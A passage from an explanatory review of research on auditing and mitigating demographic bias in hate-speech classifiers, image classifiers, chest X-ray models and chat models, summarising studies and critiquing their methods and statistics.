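Some of the models had already undergone mitigation, with mixed results. Adding training comments with swapped identity words cut BERT's average unfairness on race from 3.17 points to 0.50. But the gap between the two racial groups in the share of toxic comments the model missed grew from 10.0 points to 18.5.

The researchers also used attribution to mitigate bias, by penalizing high attribution scores on identity words during training. In BERT, a penalty on integrated gradients lowered average unfairness on race from 3.6 points to 3.0 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. When they tuned the penalty to reduce the gap in missed toxic comments, that gap fell from 8.9 points to 2.1. But the gap in false positives grew from 1.0 points to 3.3 when they tuned the penalty to reduce it.

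This mitigation could stop attribution from working as a detector, because it suppresses the scores that an auditor would check. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the correlation test on versions of BERT trained with various attribution penalties. Occlusion and most L2 scores remained about as informative as before. Attention scores became much less informative, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. Integrated gradients also became less informative after training with gradient-based penalties. Occlusion probably remained informative because it measures a change in the output, as the unfairness score does, while attention weights are only an intermediate step.

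An auditor can use these correlations to identify a model's suspect predictions, but not to compare models. Wang and colleagues tried to rank mitigated and unmitigated models by their average attribution on identity words, but no attribution method ranked them as well as the simpler method of swapping words in a separate sample of comments. Word swapping ranked the prompted language models perfectly. The researchers suspect that mitigation changes the attributions themselves, which would mean that scores from a mitigated model can't be compared with scores from the original.

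### Saliency maps of smiling faces

In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) compared saliency maps, which show the attribution of every pixel in an image, before and after mitigation. They trained a classifier to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs and treated wearing a necktie, or in another version a hat, as the protected attribute. A necktie is a proxy for sex, but it has the advantage of occupying a small area that the researchers could mark with a box. They varied how strongly neckties and smiles were correlated in the training data, and tested on data in which the two were unrelated.

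The attribution measures were the share of total attribution inside the box, the average drop in attribution there after mitigation, and the share of pixels in the box whose attribution fell. The fairness measure was equalised odds, calculated as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates between people with and without neckties.

Most mitigations narrowed this gap, and those that changed the network usually also reduced attribution inside the box. Fine-tuning with the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues did best on equalised odds and improved most of the box measurements, although the maps looked only modestly different. Concept-removal methods, which suppress the necktie's direction in the representation, changed the maps most. They also improved equalised odds without being trained for it, but they lowered accuracy. Adjusting the classifier's cut-off left the maps unchanged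 because it doesn't alter the network.

Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairness and attention to the protected region are linked in both directions. This doesn't always hold, since adjusting the cut-off can narrow an error gap without affecting attention. The measurements are also flawed because attributions can be negative, and in some of the original maps the necktie counted strongly against a smile. A drop in the box's attribution from 0.1 to −0.3 looks like an improvement even though the necktie now has more influence. The researchers did not edit neckties out of photographs to check whether the predictions changed.

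In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tinted the hulls in ship photographs so that hull colour helped predict the label. They trained classifiers with and without mitigation, then recoloured the hulls and counted how many correct predictions flipped. They also measured how much attribution fell on the hull, using integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds a map from one of the network's later layers.

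| Training | Predictions that flip | Grad-CAM on hull | Integrated gradients on hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 34% | 21% |
| Focused on the worst-performing group | 20% | 33% | 18% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 12% | 31% | 20% |

The best mitigation cut the classifier's use of hull colour by more than two-thirds, but the attribution maps hardly changed. The maps correctly showed where the shortcut was, but not how much the classifier relied on it. Maps also don't show what the classifier detected in a region, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests is one reason they often fail to help people understand a model. For example, an auditor can't tell from a map that highlights the mouth whether the classifier responded to a smile or to lipstick.

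### Attributes that do not fit in a box

Sex affects much of a face, so an auditor can't draw a box around the features that indicate it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train a second model to predict sex and compare its attribution maps with those of the model being audited. They divide the images into regions, rank the regions by attribution for each model, and measure how closely the rankings agree after subtracting the agreement explained by a third model, which is trained for the original task on balanced data.

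The researchers tested this on classifiers for blond hair. In the most biased training set, only 50 of 10,000 photographs showed blond men or non-blond women. With that set, the adjusted correlation between the hair classifier's ranking and the sex classifier's was 0.96, and it turned negative as the researchers balanced the data. A probe for sex, by contrast, scored about the same on the biased and balanced classifiers.

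The comparison therefore tracked the bias in training better than the probe did, though agreement between maps is only correlational evidence that a model uses the protected attribute. The method also needs images in which the same region shows roughly the same part of the face. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that pooling attributions across a dataset assumes a shortcut appears in the same place in every image.

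### Comparing attributions between groups

Attributions can also reveal differences that parity hides. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), a paper on medical images, notes that a small gap in outputs between groups can conceal large differences in how the model produced them, because those differences can cancel out. In the hair-length model, for example, men gain more from experience and women gain more from hair length. These advantages cancel out in the average scores, but attributions broken down by sex would show both.

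This comparison assumes that the explanations are equally accurate for both groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this assumption for methods that explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its predictions. Using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice, they found that how accurately the simpler model reproduced those predictions differed by up to 7% between groups.

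They also prove that the simple model's parity gap differs from the original model's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average imitation errors. Suppose the original model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the simple model approves 55% and 45%. The average errors are −5 points for men and +5 for women, so the simple model shows a gap of 10 points when the real one is 20.

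### Signals that the auditor does not suspect

In the hate-speech and face audits, the auditors already knew what to check, which was a list of identity words in the first and a box around the necktie in the second. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the auditor does not know which feature to check. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, using a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a signal for one class. They counted a model as reliant on a signal if adding it switched more than 85% of other images to that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal.

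They then scored the similarity of attribution maps from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. These are the results for four gradient-based methods on hand X-rays, with the tag as the signal:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Reliant model on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal models on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.75 |

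The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they often also highlighted it when the model did not use it, which would cause false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed dependence on the blurred background.

The last row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and examines only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor. The scores alone support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because the maps did differ: three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which the researchers treat as weak similarity. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals. But an auditor with a single model has no normal version to compare it with, and wouldn't know which differences matter.

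A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, provides more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a model that relied on a planted signal was 4. Among participants who had not been warned about planted signals, each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median only to 3. Among those who had been warned, the median was still 3 with gradient maps, and it fell to 2 only with a method that measures sensitivity to a concept named by the auditor.

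Auditors could easily miss the influence of dialect on hate-speech classifiers. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found systematic prejudice against African-American English in these classifiers. A classifier may respond to spelling and grammar throughout a comment that contains no identity words, and an audit that scores only a list of those words would find none to score in that comment.

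## Chest X-ray models that encode race, sex and age

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, including chest X-rays, although radiologists widely assumed that such images do not reveal it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, all on images from hospitals not used in training. AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

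This raised the possibility that networks trained to detect disease also encode race and rely on it. A year earlier, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had found that X-ray classifiers labelled ill patients as healthy more often when those patients belonged to under-served groups, such as Black or female patients.

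### How can a network detect race?

Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations by trying to predict race from other information about the patients:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-ray with bone density information removed (Black patients) | 0.95 to 0.96 |

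None of these factors comes close to explaining the results, and neither does any single part of the image. Networks could usually predict race from one ninth of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole image. They could still predict it after a filter had removed all visible anatomy and left only fine texture. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by cropping or blurring the image.

The researchers concede that a combination of features could be partly responsible. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites later research that found that recording parameters, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, contribute in a major way. If a hospital uses one position more often for one group, the position is a proxy for race.

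Proxies of this kind seem to matter more for images of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but their race predictions were less accurate and generalised poorly to other institutions. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced most of the race signal in heart MRI scans to regions outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Cropping tightly around the heart made race harder to predict.

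### Why encoding does not establish use

To find out whether disease networks encode race, Gichoya and colleagues trained a probe for race on the representation of one such network. The probe succeeded, and they concluded that such networks are at risk of using race in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated this test with three other networks for comparison. These are the results on CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays from Stanford:

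| Network | AUC for White, Asian and Black patients |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78, 0.80 and 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77, 0.79 and 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70, 0.75 and 0.67 |

The photograph network scored as well as the disease networks, even though it was never trained on X-rays and so could not have learned to use race for diagnosis. The test therefore shows that X-rays contain information about race and that many networks preserve it. A disease network could encode this information without using it, like model 3 in the lending example.

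Glocker and colleagues compare the test to a diagnostic test that catches every case but may raise false alarms. This comparison slightly overstates the test's sensitivity, because a trained linear probe can miss information that a linear cut-off uses, as in the earlier example with four kinds of biography.

They next used principal component analysis to find the directions in which patients differ most in the disease network's 1,024-number representation. The leading direction separated healthy patients from those with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They saw no obvious pattern by race or sex, but younger patients clustered with the healthy ones. They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It encoded race and sex much more strongly than the disease network did, mostly in different directions from disease, and detected disease no better.

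Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease network used race, but their methods could miss a weak effect. In statistical tests, Black patients' scores for pleural effusion did differ from those of the other two racial groups. The researchers also didn't edit race in the representation to see whether the diagnosis changed.

### Matching the patients in the test set

A racial gap in error rates can also come from differences between the patients in the test set. In CheXpert, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than White and Asian patients, and fewer of them had pleural effusion. Glocker and colleagues left the models unchanged but resampled the test sets of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, so that the racial groups were equal in size and matched in age and disease rates.

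| Rate, before and after matching | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients labelled healthy, CheXpert | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 23% and 20% |
| Ill patients labelled healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% and 20% | 17% and 19% | 25% and 21% |
| Pleural effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% and 78% | 78% and 80% | 71% and 72% |
| Pleural effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% and 85% | 84% and 82% | 79% and 80% |

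Matching removed most of the racial gap in how often ill patients were labelled healthy, the kind of error Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had studied. This suggests that much of the gap reflected differences in age and disease mix. The gap in detecting pleural effusion remained, so it needs another explanation.

Matching groups by resampling helps explain a disparity, but the disparity can still harm patients. Among the actual patients in Boston, the model labelled 25% of ill Black patients healthy, compared with 19% of ill White patients. Resampling also can't correct wrong diagnoses in the records, such as a disease that doctors systematically missed in one group.

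### Shortcut testing

Changing a patient's race or sex in an X-ray is much harder for an auditor than changing the name on a résumé. Parikh and colleagues point out that it could also change anatomy, physiology and how a disease appears, and the result depends on which of these the auditor holds fixed. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead change, during training, how strongly a network encodes the attribute.

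A shortcut usually means reliance on a correlation that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Brown and colleagues use a narrower definition, because age can be a legitimate clue to disease. They count an effect of age as a shortcut if it changes how fair the model is without considerably improving its accuracy. For age, the test works like this:

1. Train a network to detect a disease, with a second output that predicts the patient's age. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen number before it reaches the shared layers. A positive number strengthens the encoding of age, and a negative one weakens it, as in adversarial training.
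2. Repeat this with 25 different multipliers and five random starting points each, which gives 125 models.
3. Train a linear probe to predict age from each model's representation. The average error in years measures how strongly the model encodes age. For chest X-rays, a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, while guessing the average age every time had an error of 13.6.
4. Measure unfairness by how steeply the model's true and false positive rates change with age.
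5. Discard models that detect the disease poorly, and calculate the correlation between encoding and unfairness across the rest.

The test indicates a shortcut if the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair. Brown and colleagues first applied it to pleural effusion. They then dropped some patients from the training data to strengthen the link between age and disease in one version and remove it in another. They also tested the detection of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with race as the attribute, and of acne in photographs of skin. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding tended to be less fair.

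| Condition and attribute | Age difference between patients with and without it | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, stronger link | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, link removed | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly and race | not applicable | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

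The effusion results are good evidence that the test works, because the correlation rose and fell with the link the researchers had planted. They also show that a probe alone is a poor measure of how much a model's error rates vary with age. Among models that predicted age with an error of about nine years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the link was removed and by 47% when it was strengthened.

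For cardiomegaly, some variants were fairer than the original model and just as accurate, so a developer could use one of them instead.

The acne model encoded age strongly and was unfair, with error rates that changed by up to 53% per decade of age. Brown and colleagues found no shortcut and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or the data containing too few of them. However, the correlation for acne was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. With about 120 models in each test, chance could account for the difference. The p-value also depends on how many variants the researchers train, so the acne result might have been positive if they had trained more.

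The results of shortcut testing also apply more to a training method than to any single trained model. The test doesn't measure how much of the unfairness comes from the shortcut. Weakening a model's encoding of age may also remove signs of disease that are more common at certain ages, so a change in fairness may not come from age alone.

### Do fairness gains carry over to other hospitals?

Even a successful mitigation may work only at the hospital that supplied the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

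- Two methods give more weight to some groups during training. ReSample rebalances the data, and GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the worst results.
- Two adversarial methods remove group information from the representation. DANN does this for all patients together, while CDANN does it separately for patients with and without the disease.
- The last method averages the model's weights over the course of training, which is meant to help it work on new data in general.

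The researchers defined unfairness as the gap between groups in the share of ill patients whom the model missed. With ordinary training, this gap was as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute that they highlighted. Unlike Brown and colleagues' comparison, this one holds the dataset fixed, but it doesn't show that encoding causes the gap, because a training method could reduce both for separate reasons.

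Mitigation worked well on new patients from the Boston collection. Ordinary models for cardiomegaly had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, which GroupDRO and DANN could close with little loss of overall performance. But when the task was identifying healthy X-rays, the fairer a model was, the more its calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease) differed between groups.

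These gains often did not carry over to the other collections. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and sex and race combined, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

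For example, a model trained in California missed illness at almost the same rate in women and men there. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about three points.

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice, using 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose representation encoded the least information about the attribute led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps on the external datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN did best.

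This finding is a reason to measure encoding, even though it doesn't prove that the models use the encoded attributes. But the evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. Some are below $10^{-90}$, and 42 combinations are too few to produce values that small. The researchers appear to have treated 1,000 resamples of their results as separate observations. The finding is also less certain for race than for age or sex, because only one of the five external collections, CheXpert, records race.

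DANN's success is also surprising given a theorem in Parikh and colleagues' paper. Suppose a disease becomes more or less common in one group, but patients with and without it look the same as before. If a representation has the same distribution in every group among patients with the same diagnosis, it will still have this property after the change, whereas a match across all patients together is not preserved. CDANN aims for a match within each diagnosis and DANN for a match across all patients, so we would expect CDANN to do better at a new hospital. A likely explanation is that neither method removes all the group information, and that hospitals also differ in their machines and patients, which the theorem does not allow for.

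Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration relies on developers' own assessments of clinical AI models and does not require developers to validate the models at outside hospitals.

### Erasing attributes from general-purpose X-ray models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many images, and train only a small classifier on its representations. These models also encode race, sex and age. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one on 480 chest X-rays and found that it encoded more of this information than three experienced radiologists could detect.

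Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, examined six foundation models on 230,697 X-rays. They removed information that a linear model could use to predict an attribute from the models' representations, trained new classifiers for ten findings and measured how much the AUC fell.

| Attribute removed | AUC of a probe before removal | Average fall in AUC for the ten findings |
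|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Classifiers depended most on attributes strongly associated with the findings, whether or not those attributes were the easiest to detect. Kim and colleagues treat a small fall in AUC without an attribute as a sign that the classifier hardly used it. But the fall measures how much the attribute helps accuracy. A classifier that used race as a harmful shortcut might lose no accuracy without it, so this test could miss the most important case.

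AUC differed by an average of 0.071 between the best-served and worst-served racial groups. Removing linearly encoded race information only reduced this gap to 0.070, so that information contributes little to it. A nonlinear probe could still recover race after the removal, with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex classifier might use it.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a larger effect for age. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from two foundation models, then trained small neural networks to detect disease in CheXpert. Without erasure, these classifiers labelled ill patients under 40 as healthy more often than ill patients aged 60 to 80. Erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 points to 5.4 with BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays. Changes in the gap between Black and White patients were too uncertain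 to interpret.

The two studies differ partly because they measure different gaps. If a classifier adds the same amount to every older patient's score, the ranking of patients within that age group and the group's AUC stay the same, but more older patients exceed the cut-off for disease. Kim and colleagues removed age along with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, and checked only whether the gap in AUC narrowed, which it did not. Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed cut-off, where such a shift would be visible.

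Erasure was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe still recovered sex from RAD-DINO's representations with an AUC of 0.994, almost as high as before erasure. Because the researchers erased three attributes at once, the improvement for younger patients may not come from removing age alone.

### When an attribute is medically relevant

Doctors take age and sex into account for good reason. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and many heart and lung conditions become more common with age. Removing this information can harm the patients its removal is meant to protect.

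Suppose 200 of 1,000 older patients and 20 of 1,000 younger patients have a disease. A shadow appears on the X-rays of half the patients with the disease and a tenth of those without it. Among older patients with the shadow, 100 are ill and 80 are well, so the probability of disease is 56%. Among younger patients with the shadow, 10 are ill and 98 are well, so the probability is 9%.

If the hospital investigates anyone whose risk is above 50%, a model that uses age refers the older patients with the shadow. It detects half of the ill older patients and none of the ill younger ones, an equal-opportunity gap of 50 percentage points. A model that can't use age gives everyone with the shadow a risk of 38% and refers nobody. The gap falls to zero only because the model misses 100 more ill people. With a cut-off of 30%, the model without age would refer everyone with the shadow. It would find ten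 more ill younger patients than the first model, but 98 healthy younger patients would undergo unnecessary tests.

Askari and Golnari's results may show this trade-off. Before erasure, BiomedCLIP's classifier was 2.7 points less likely to miss illness in patients over 80 than in those aged 60 to 80, but afterwards it was 3.5 points more likely to miss it in the older group.

Race is a harder case than age or sex because it may affect disease indirectly, for instance through poverty. Yang and colleagues note that this link can vary between places and over time, so a model that has learned it correctly in one city may be wrong in another. They suggest matching a model's reliance on an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect, but let those who deploy the model decide whether race should serve as a proxy for causes such as poverty.

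Parikh and colleagues tested how much diagnostic accuracy is lost when developers remove sex from X-ray models. They deleted half of the women with the disease from the CheXpert data, which made the disease rates of women and men very different, and then made the representations of the two sexes as similar as they could. These are their results for edema, or fluid in the lungs:

| Training | Disease AUC | Sex probe AUC | Equalised odds gap | Gap in positive predictive value |
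|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 10 points | 8 points |
| Sexes matched across all patients | 0.83 | 0.62 | 5 points | 16 points |
| Sexes matched among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 2 points | 13 points |

Accuracy barely fell and the equalised odds gap shrank, whereas in the census data the gap had grown when the researchers matched everyone together. However, positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, was no longer nearly equal for women and men, so a doctor could not give a positive result nearly the same weight for both. The results for cardiomegaly followed the same pattern.

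Matching patients by diagnosis gave better results than matching everyone, but it can hide differences in severity. If women with a disease tend to be more seriously ill than men with it, matching still makes their representations look alike, so the same score will indicate more serious illness in women.

Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only as much demographic information as accurate and fair diagnosis requires. That amount is difficult to measure, and developers still often report how accurately demographic attributes can be predicted, which is simpler. For example, *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), which proposes a new mitigation, compares groups' error rates but also treats lower accuracy in predicting age, sex and ethnicity as an improvement in itself.

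## Chat models that reject stereotypes but still make biased associations

Developers build a chat model from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text that includes stereotypes. They turn it into an assistant through post-training, also called alignment. In one common form, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If a user asks whether women are bad at managing people, raters prefer an answer that rejects the idea, so the model learns to reject it.

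A chat model trained to reject stereotypes can learn to recognise requests for them and disagree or refuse, without unlearning the word patterns behind them. Those patterns can still shape its output when a prompt doesn't look like a question about prejudice.

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models on examples of preferred and rejected answers, and tested them every 100 steps. In one test, the models rated how far they agreed with a stereotyped sentence. In the other, they filled two blanks in a sentence from a shuffled list, for example of men's and women's names. During training, agreement with the stereotypes fell to almost nothing, but the share of stereotyped choices in the second test stayed about the same.

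### Word pairs and decisions

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people report when asked, from implicit bias, which is measured indirectly. The best-known indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test, records how quickly people sort words by pressing keys. Someone who sincerely supports equality may still sort faster when "women" and "family" share a key than when "women" and "career" do.

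Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the test for chat models. Their starting point was GPT-4, which looked almost unbiased on three standard benchmarks. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of questions that invited a stereotype but lacked the facts for an answer. In the new test, the model receives a list of words and two group labels, and must write one label after each word. If the labels are "girl" and "boy" and the words are school subjects, the score is

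$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{humanities labelled "girl"}}{\text{all subjects labelled "girl"}} + \frac{\text{sciences labelled "boy"}}{\text{all subjects labelled "boy"}} - 1$$

A score of 0 means no association, 1 means a complete stereotype, and −1 means the reverse of that stereotype. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them in the sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. With the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

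The researchers tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 (two GPT, two Claude and four based on Llama) on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found bias on 19 of the 21. The strongest racial associations linked the word "black" with unpleasantness, guilt and weapons. Associations with African and Arab names were weaker, and there were none with Asian or Hispanic names.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided which of two roles to assign to each. Given a married couple, Julia and Ben, and workshops on weddings and management, GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia. The models refused about 20% of these requests but none of the word-list requests. The published test statistics imply that the average association score was about 0.4 standard deviations above zero, and that roughly 61% of the decisions disadvantaged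 the marginalised group, where 50% would be neutral.

Asking a model to compare two people revealed more bias than asking it to judge one. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about female students without a comparison, its answer was yes 91% of the time for science and 100% of the time for humanities.

### Do the associations predict decisions?

In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the researchers linked the two tests by giving GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt and comparing its score on the first with its decision on the second. Each extra point on the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a model discriminated half the time at a score of 0, it would do so 73% of the time at a score of 1.

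This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 could still read its own word list when it made the decision and may have just stayed consistent with it. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran each trial in a fresh session, which should prevent this. They tested ten models on medical stereotypes, and associations again predicted decisions. But the association and decision tasks can be nearly the same question. In their example, the model first assigns "Jeffery" or "Anna" to words that include "confident" and "submissive", and later decides which of two surgeons, Jeffery or Anna, should take the "confident" role and which the "submissive" one.

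### Llama 3 before and after post-training

Because Bai and colleagues tested only finished chat models, they couldn't tell whether post-training had weakened or strengthened the associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share their initial training.

The study used 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An implicit prompt asks the model to write "black" or "white" after each of two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", using each label once. The matching explicit prompt asks how much the model agrees that one label goes with "grenade" and the other with "walkman". Other prompts use words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives. The table shows the share of responses that linked "black", or a Black name, with the negative word.

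| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agreement with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit: "black" and "white", described as colours | not reported | 93.6% |
| Implicit: names such as DeShawn and Jake | not reported | 38.5% |

For implicit prompts, an unbiased model would score 50%. Post-training therefore reduced explicit bias while moving the word pairings much further from neutral.

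The 38.5% for names is below 50%, so it isn't neutral either. The aligned model may have given the negative word to the white name more often than to the Black one. Some of the other responses may also have been refusals or unusable answers, which the measure counts as unbiased.

In Zhao and colleagues' small models, however, the indirect score stayed level during training. There is therefore stronger evidence that post-training leaves associations in place than that it amplifies them.

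### Race or colour inside the model

Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model reads "black" in the word game as a colour, so the prompt never triggers what the model learned about racial stereotypes. They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into another:

1. Run the model on an implicit prompt and save its representation of "black" or "white" at one layer.
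2. Give the model a new prompt that asks whether the word "something" refers to race or color, and overwrite its representation of "something" with the saved one.
3. Measure how much the probabilities of the answers "color" and "race" rise, and subtract the rise for "race" from the rise for "color".

A positive average score across layers means the saved representation acts more like a colour, and a negative one means it acts more like a race.

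| Words in the implicit prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words behave almost exactly like explicit colours and very differently from names. This is good evidence that the model represents them mainly as colours.

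The comparison with the base model is less convincing. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's near-zero scores as awareness of both meanings. But its scores for names and explicit colours are also nearly the same, so the method may work poorly on that model. In a second analysis, the models described their own representations in words, and the aligned model produced 74% fewer descriptions related to race. That could also be because the model learned to avoid writing about race.

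The 8B model is also a poor example of a model that rejects stereotypes, because its explicit bias was still 61.1% after alignment, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model.

### Making the model represent race

Sun and colleagues tried to reduce bias in the aligned 8B model by making it encode more about race, whereas most mitigations try to make a model encode less. They saved the model's representations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the representations in early layers worked best, while inserting them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

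They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous sentence about "black" and "white" led to a statement about race. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and applied it to different layers:

| Version of the model | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 97.3% | 61.1% | 0.7% |
| Early layers fine-tuned | 42.3% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
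| Late layers fine-tuned | 58.7% | 15.1% | 17.4% |

The last column comes from the tests of explicit bias, where a vague reply could be mistaken for an unbiased one. Fine-tuning the early layers largely avoided this problem.

The first experiment is direct evidence that the pairings depend on how the model represents the two words. In the second, the model may instead have learned to discuss bias whenever it sees "black" and "white", because many of the training answers discuss discrimination. One, for example, is about leaders who face different expectations "based on societal biases". The researchers did not compare this training with training on examples that mention race but not discrimination.

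### Do word games measure bias against people?

English links darkness with bad things and light with good ones, regardless of any view about people, so a model could pair "black" with "horrible" without depending on race. Sun and colleagues' results support this objection, since telling the model to treat the words as colours hardly changed its answers, while using names removed the stereotype. They reply that an association counts as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a Black patient or tenant.

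Zhao and colleagues' race test uses names instead of colour words. The model picks two names from a list of five typically white and five typically Black ones, and the researchers count a stereotype if it matches a white name with a good word and a Black name with a bad one. Six leading chat models did this in 27% to 46% of trials. These scores are not clear evidence of racial stereotyping, because a model that picked two names at random would score 28%, and one that always picked a name from each group but matched them with the words at random would score 50%. The evidence on gender is much stronger. The same models matched men and women with stereotypical occupations in 73% to 100% of trials.

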